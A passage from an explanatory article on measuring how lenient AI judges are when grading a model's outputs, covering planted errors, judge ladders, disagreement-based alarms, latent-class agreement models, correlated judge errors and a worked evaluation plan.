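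The system withheld every planted error that a fixed rule could catch, such as a reference to a table that doesn't exist. For errors that only an AI judge could catch, it withheld 70% to 90%, depending on the kind. But it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced on its own. It also withheld 35.7% of the correct answers, so on natural errors it did little better than withholding answers at random. (A model supplied the labels for the natural errors by comparing answers with a reference, so these figures are less certain.)

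One likely reason is that a generator tends to avoid the errors it can recognise, so the errors left in its work tend to look right to a judge that is no more capable. The surrounding text may also reveal a planted error, because it was written to fit the correct version. GLM-5 caught the altered answer in Blanco's example this way.

AI-written errors may also be unusually tidy. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) found that AI models mostly wrote programs with a single logical error, while 28.3% of real student programs had faults outside the standard categories. Ospanov and colleagues' judges agreed slightly less with the correct marks when people, rather than an AI model, had planted the errors. But planted errors can also be harder to detect than natural ones, as the vague answers in the LoCoMo audit apparently were.

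A corrected score can be far too high if the judge accepts more of the generator's own errors than of the planted errors used to measure its error rate. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct outputs and 15% of planted errors, and gives a score of 70%. Correcting the score with those rates gives 69%. If the judge accepts 50% of the generator's own errors, the true pass rate is only 44%.

### Judge ladders

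A judge ladder avoids this problem by using the generator's real outputs. The evaluator gives the same outputs and prompt to judges of increasing ability and compares their scores. If the scores keep falling as the judges get stronger, the weaker judges were probably lenient, and the strongest may be too.

Four of the judges that Sun and colleagues tested on computer-using agents make a good series from weaker to stronger. The agents' success rate would have been 74% as judged by Qwen3-VL-30B, 59% by GPT-4o, 47% by GPT-5.5 and 46% by Claude Opus 4.8. The true rate was 43%, and an evaluator without labels could have concluded from these scores that the first two judges were far too lenient and that the true rate was probably not much above 46%.

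A falling score can also mean that the judges are getting harsher. GPT-5.2's score of 36% would have looked like another step down, but it was that low only because GPT-5.2 rejected so many successful runs. Every judge on the ladder should therefore also grade some work that experts have confirmed is correct. If a judge rejects much of that work, its low score isn't evidence that the other judges were lenient.

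When the score stops falling as the judges get stronger, the judges may all be accurate, or they may all be accepting the same wrong outputs. The second possibility is a particular risk when all the judges come from one company. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, the Qwen3 judges with 1.7 and 32 billion parameters picked the better answer 77.9% and 76.9% of the time on one dataset. MiniMax-M2.7 reached 85.7% on the same dataset, though further improvement would have seemed impossible if only the Qwen3 judges had been tested. On an adversarial dataset, Qwen3-32B reached 67.8% and GLM-5.1 reached 90.0%. These figures measure the judges' accuracy rather than their leniency.

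A plateau in scores is more reassuring when the judges have an answer key. The twelve judges in the exam study had one, and their average marks ranged from 0.845 to 0.889, from the cheapest judge to the most expensive. Without a key, scores can level off well above their true value as judges get stronger, because even the best judge can't recognise the generator's remaining errors.

### An alarm that needs no answer key

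The verdicts already collected from the ladder allow another check. If two judges give different pass-or-fail verdicts on 30% of the outputs, one of them is wrong on each of those outputs, so at least one judge is wrong on 15% or more of the total. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) bases an alarm on this kind of reasoning. The evaluator sets a minimum accuracy, and a program goes through every possible count of each label in the unknown answer key. The alarm goes off if no set of counts would let all the judges reach that minimum.

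In Corrada-Emmanuel's example, two graders, GPT-4 and the team that built the MT-Bench benchmark, compared 25 pairs of answers. One grader chose answer A 5 times, answer B 10 times and a tie 10 times. The other chose A 4 times, B 18 times and a tie 3 times. Suppose each grader must get at least 70% of the true A's, the true B's and the true ties right. The second grader chose A only 4 times, so there can be at most 5 true A's. It chose a tie only 3 times, so there can be at most 4 true ties. The first grader chose B only 10 times, so there can be at most 14 true B's. These limits add up to 23, but there were 25 pairs, so at least one grader must be below 70% in at least one category.

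Corrada-Emmanuel reports that the alarm would also go off at a standard of 50%. This seems to be a mistake, because an answer key with 5 A's, 15 B's and 5 ties fits all the published verdicts, and with that key both graders could get at least 60% of each label right.

For pass-or-fail judges, the same reasoning gives a simple rule. Suppose two judges mark the same outputs, and both have a TPR and a true negative rate (TNR) of at least *t*. The correct outputs then make up at most (lower score) / *t* of the total, and the wrong ones at most (1 − higher score) / *t*. Together they must make up everything, so

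*t* ≤ 1 − (higher score − lower score)

Qwen3-VL-30B's and GPT-5.2's scores were 38 points apart, so at least one of the two judges must have had a true positive rate or true negative rate of 62% or less. Qwen's true negative rate was 46%.

If a valid answer key exists, the alarm never goes off falsely. But it can't identify which judge is faulty, and it doesn't go off when judges accept the same wrong outputs. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) points out that two experts who agree completely could have any level of accuracy.

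### Estimating error rates from agreement

Agreement models go further and estimate each judge's error rates, but they need stronger assumptions. The best known is a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. According to *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), it estimates the hidden true labels and the annotators' error rates together. With AI judges, it works like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each output as a first guess at the truth.
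2. Calculate each judge's TPR and FPR against that guess.
3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each output is correct.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

In the third step, the odds that an output is correct start at *s* / (1 − *s*). Each acceptance multiplies them by that judge's TPR / FPR, and each rejection by FNR / TNR. The judge in the running example has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.30, so an acceptance multiplies the odds by about 3, while a rejection divides them by 14. A lenient judge's rejections therefore change the odds much more than its acceptances do, which is why a veto by a few judges worked well on the Python feedback.

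With only two judges, the evaluator needs two groups of outputs. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* (Lewis and Torgerson, 2012) explains this method, which Hui and Walter developed for medical tests with no reliable reference. Suppose judges A and B both mark outputs from a group of easier tasks and a group of harder ones. The six unknowns are each group's true pass rate and each judge's TPR and FPR. In each group, an output can get one of four results (both judges accept it, only A does, only B does, or neither does). The four shares must add up to 100%, so each group provides three independent numbers, and the two groups provide six.

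To solve for the unknowns, write *J* for a judge's TPR − FPR and *D* for the difference between the two true pass rates. Each judge's scores for the two groups differ by *J* × *D*. Good outputs tend to get both judges' approval, so the share that both accept is larger than the product of their scores. If their errors are independent, this excess is

*C* = *s*(1 − *s*) × *J*_A × *J*_B

Dividing *C* by the product of the two judges' score differences removes both *J*s:

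*C* / (A's score difference × B's score difference) = *s*(1 − *s*) / *D*²

This gives one equation for each group, and the only unknowns are the two pass rates.

Judge A is the one in the running example, and judge B has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.20. The true pass rates are 70% on the easier tasks and 30% on the harder ones. A's scores are 75.5% and 49.5%, and B's are 69% and 41%, so the differences are 0.26 and 0.28. On the easier tasks, both judges accept 61.65% of the outputs, so *C* is 0.6165 − 0.755 × 0.69, or about 0.0956. *C* is the same on the harder tasks. Dividing *C* by 0.26 × 0.28 gives 1.3125 for each group. If the easier tasks have the higher pass rate, only 0.70 and 0.30 fit, since 0.70 × 0.30 / 0.40² = 1.3125. A's *J* is then 0.26 / 0.40 = 0.65, and its FPR is 0.755 − 0.70 × 0.65 = 0.30, which matches the true value. The same steps recover B's rates, and none of them require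 labels.

This works only if the two groups' pass rates clearly differ. If they are close, the method divides by a number near zero, and Lewis and Torgerson warn that it can perform very poorly. The judges' error rates must also be the same in both groups. With AI judges, these two conditions conflict, because harder tasks are often harder to grade too, as Zhou and colleagues found.

### When judges share their mistakes

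The riskiest assumption is that, once the truth is fixed, one judge's errors are independent of the other's. Suppose a fifth of the wrong outputs are so polished that both judges treat them exactly like correct ones. Both judges reject the remaining wrong outputs more often than before, so their overall FPRs and scores stay the same. The only change is that they now agree more, both accepting 65.1% of the easier group and 37.8% of the harder one. The method then gives these estimates:

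| | Truth | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, easier tasks | 70% | 76% |
| Pass rate, harder tasks | 30% | 44% |
| Judge A's FPR | 30% | 14% |
| Judge B's FPR | 20% | 2.5% |

The model counts every polished wrong output as correct. This raises the easier group's estimated pass rate by 6 percentage points, a fifth of the 30% that are wrong, and the harder group's by 14 points, a fifth of the 70%. For the easier group, the estimate is further from the truth than either judge's raw score. The judges also look much stricter than they are, so the evaluator may trust the result more.

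This example is no more extreme than real judges. The two judges' verdicts on wrong outputs have a correlation of 0.62, slightly below the 0.66 to 0.97 measured for errors in repeated votes by one judge. Judges from different makers also share errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate logically, on 1,000 pairs that 100 people had each labelled. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. With *k* judges and an average correlation *r*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

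*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

which is about 2.2 for these nine. More judges with the same correlation could never be worth more than 1 / 0.391, or 2.6 votes. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Weighting the votes by the Dawid-Skene method recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

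Medical statisticians know this problem well. *Latent Class Analysis* notes that two tests based on a similar biological principle can both react to a condition other than the one being tested for. Lewis and Torgerson allow for this by adding a term for the tests' tendency to agree, but each extra unknown requires another independent observation, which means using more tests or more groups. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations that wrongly assuming independence biased the estimates, though they were still much better than those from treating one imperfect test as the truth. The table above shows that this advantage is not guaranteed.

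Statistical checks can sometimes detect shared errors. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) tested the common checks on simulated data from four diagnostic tests. Four judges produce 15 independent numbers for one group of outputs, and the model has only 9 unknowns, so its fit can be tested. Two judges and two groups produce six numbers for six unknowns, which leaves no way to test the fit. Even with four judges, if the same polished outputs fool all of them in the way described above, a model that wrongly assumes independent errors still fits perfectly, and no check of fit can reveal the mistake.

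Several recent methods try to model what AI judges have in common. *CARE* (2026) estimates hidden influences on all the judges, such as a liking for long or formal answers. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models dependence between judges from causes such as shared prompts, and *VoirDire* (2026) makes controlled edits to answers and measures how the judges' scores move together. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) uses one model's repeated verdicts to estimate false acceptances and rejections, allowing for correlation between the verdicts. These methods may reduce the effect of a shared preference for long answers, but they can't find an error that every judge accepts as readily as correct work, because nothing in the verdicts distinguishes the two.

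### Changing the task so that less depends on the judge

The evaluator can also ask for work that is easier to check, starting with work in which errors are visible. In Ghafouri's study, a judge that saw only the final answer could not have noticed if the agent skipped a lab test but gave the same answer. Judges that saw the agent's actions did much better, and adding the patient records raised the difference between the rates at which they flagged faulty and correct runs by another 0.39. Adding the agent's reasoning did not help overall, and it lowered the detection of misreported values by 0.18. It therefore seems better to ask a generator for its evidence than for its explanation.

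Splitting the work into parts lets ordinary programs check some of them. Ghafouri's rule-based checker verified things like the patient's identity and whether the agent had looked up the lab result before ordering a medicine. It caught different errors from the judges:

| Planted error | Caught by the rules | Caught by a majority of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped lab test | 100% | 95% |
| Misreported value | 70% | 35% |
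| Wrong unit | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong medical code | 0% | 100% |
| All eight kinds | 71% | 87% |

Together they caught 97%. The benchmark's original grader had accepted all 38 runs with a skipped lab test.

Splitting an answer into parts also has drawbacks. If a judge accepts each correct part 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will accept all ten parts of a correct answer only 82% of the time. The parts can also be right when the whole is wrong, as in the cupcake proof, which earned credit for steps built on a faulty graph.

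If the output is a program or a database query, the evaluator can run it. This catches code that crashes or numbers that don't match the data, but code based on a misreading of the question may still run without errors. Venkat and Anjali give an illustrative example of a query that counts an organisation's sites in one state. The true answer is 213, but the query returns 2 every time it is run because the organisation stopped filling in the location column years ago.

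Formal proof is the strictest option. The generator writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. A confident style doesn't affect the kernel, and the check doesn't require a judge that is better at mathematics than the generator. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, for example, solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that Lean checked.

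The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement is the intended one. For AlphaProof, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. A slightly wrong definition can turn a famous problem into an easy one, and if the conditions contradict each other, nothing satisfies them and any conclusion follows. An expert therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, but this usually takes far less time than checking a long proof. A model may also find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, so its score, the share of theorems it proves formally, is a minimum for the share it can prove.

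### A plan for one evaluation

Suppose a company wants to know how often its newest model correctly answers questions about the company's database. The model has answered 1,000 questions, no available judge is more capable than the model, and an expert needs a day to check one answer. The best judge passes 70% of the answers.

1. The evaluator collects 60 old answers that experts have confirmed. The judge accepts 57 of them, and rejects every blank or off-topic answer. Of 60 copies with an obvious planted error, such as a wrong figure, it accepts 3. Of 60 with a subtle one, such as a wrong definition used consistently, it accepts 24.

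2. Three weaker judges from different companies pass 83%, 75% and 71% of the new answers, and all three accept about 95% of the confirmed ones. The score has levelled off, so a slightly better judge would probably not change it much.

3. The two best judges disagree on 12% of the answers, so at least one of them is wrong on 6% or more. The evaluator doesn't fit an agreement model, because the judges probably share errors.

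4. A program reruns every query. In 60 of the 700 accepted answers, the figures don't match the result, so the evaluator fails them. The score is now 64%.

5. Experts spend twelve days checking 12 answers drawn at random from the remaining 640, and find that 3 are wrong.

If three-quarters of the 640 accepted answers are right, the judge accepted 480 correct answers. It also rejects about 5% of correct answers, so the total is about 480 / 0.95 = 505, or 51% of all the answers. This estimate is based on only twelve checks, so its 95% interval is wide, from 29% to 64%. The planted errors give a similar estimate. If the judge accepts 40% of the model's own errors, as it did with the subtle planted ones, the true pass rate is (0.64 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or 44%.

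The company could then publish something like "64% of the answers passed both our AI judge and a rerun of their queries. Based on 12 expert checks, we estimate that about half of all answers are correct, with a 95% interval of 29% to 64%. The judge accepted 40% of the subtle errors we planted." The evidence would not support a claim that the model is right 70% of the time. It also wouldn't show that the model beats its predecessor unless the company checked the older model's answers the same way.
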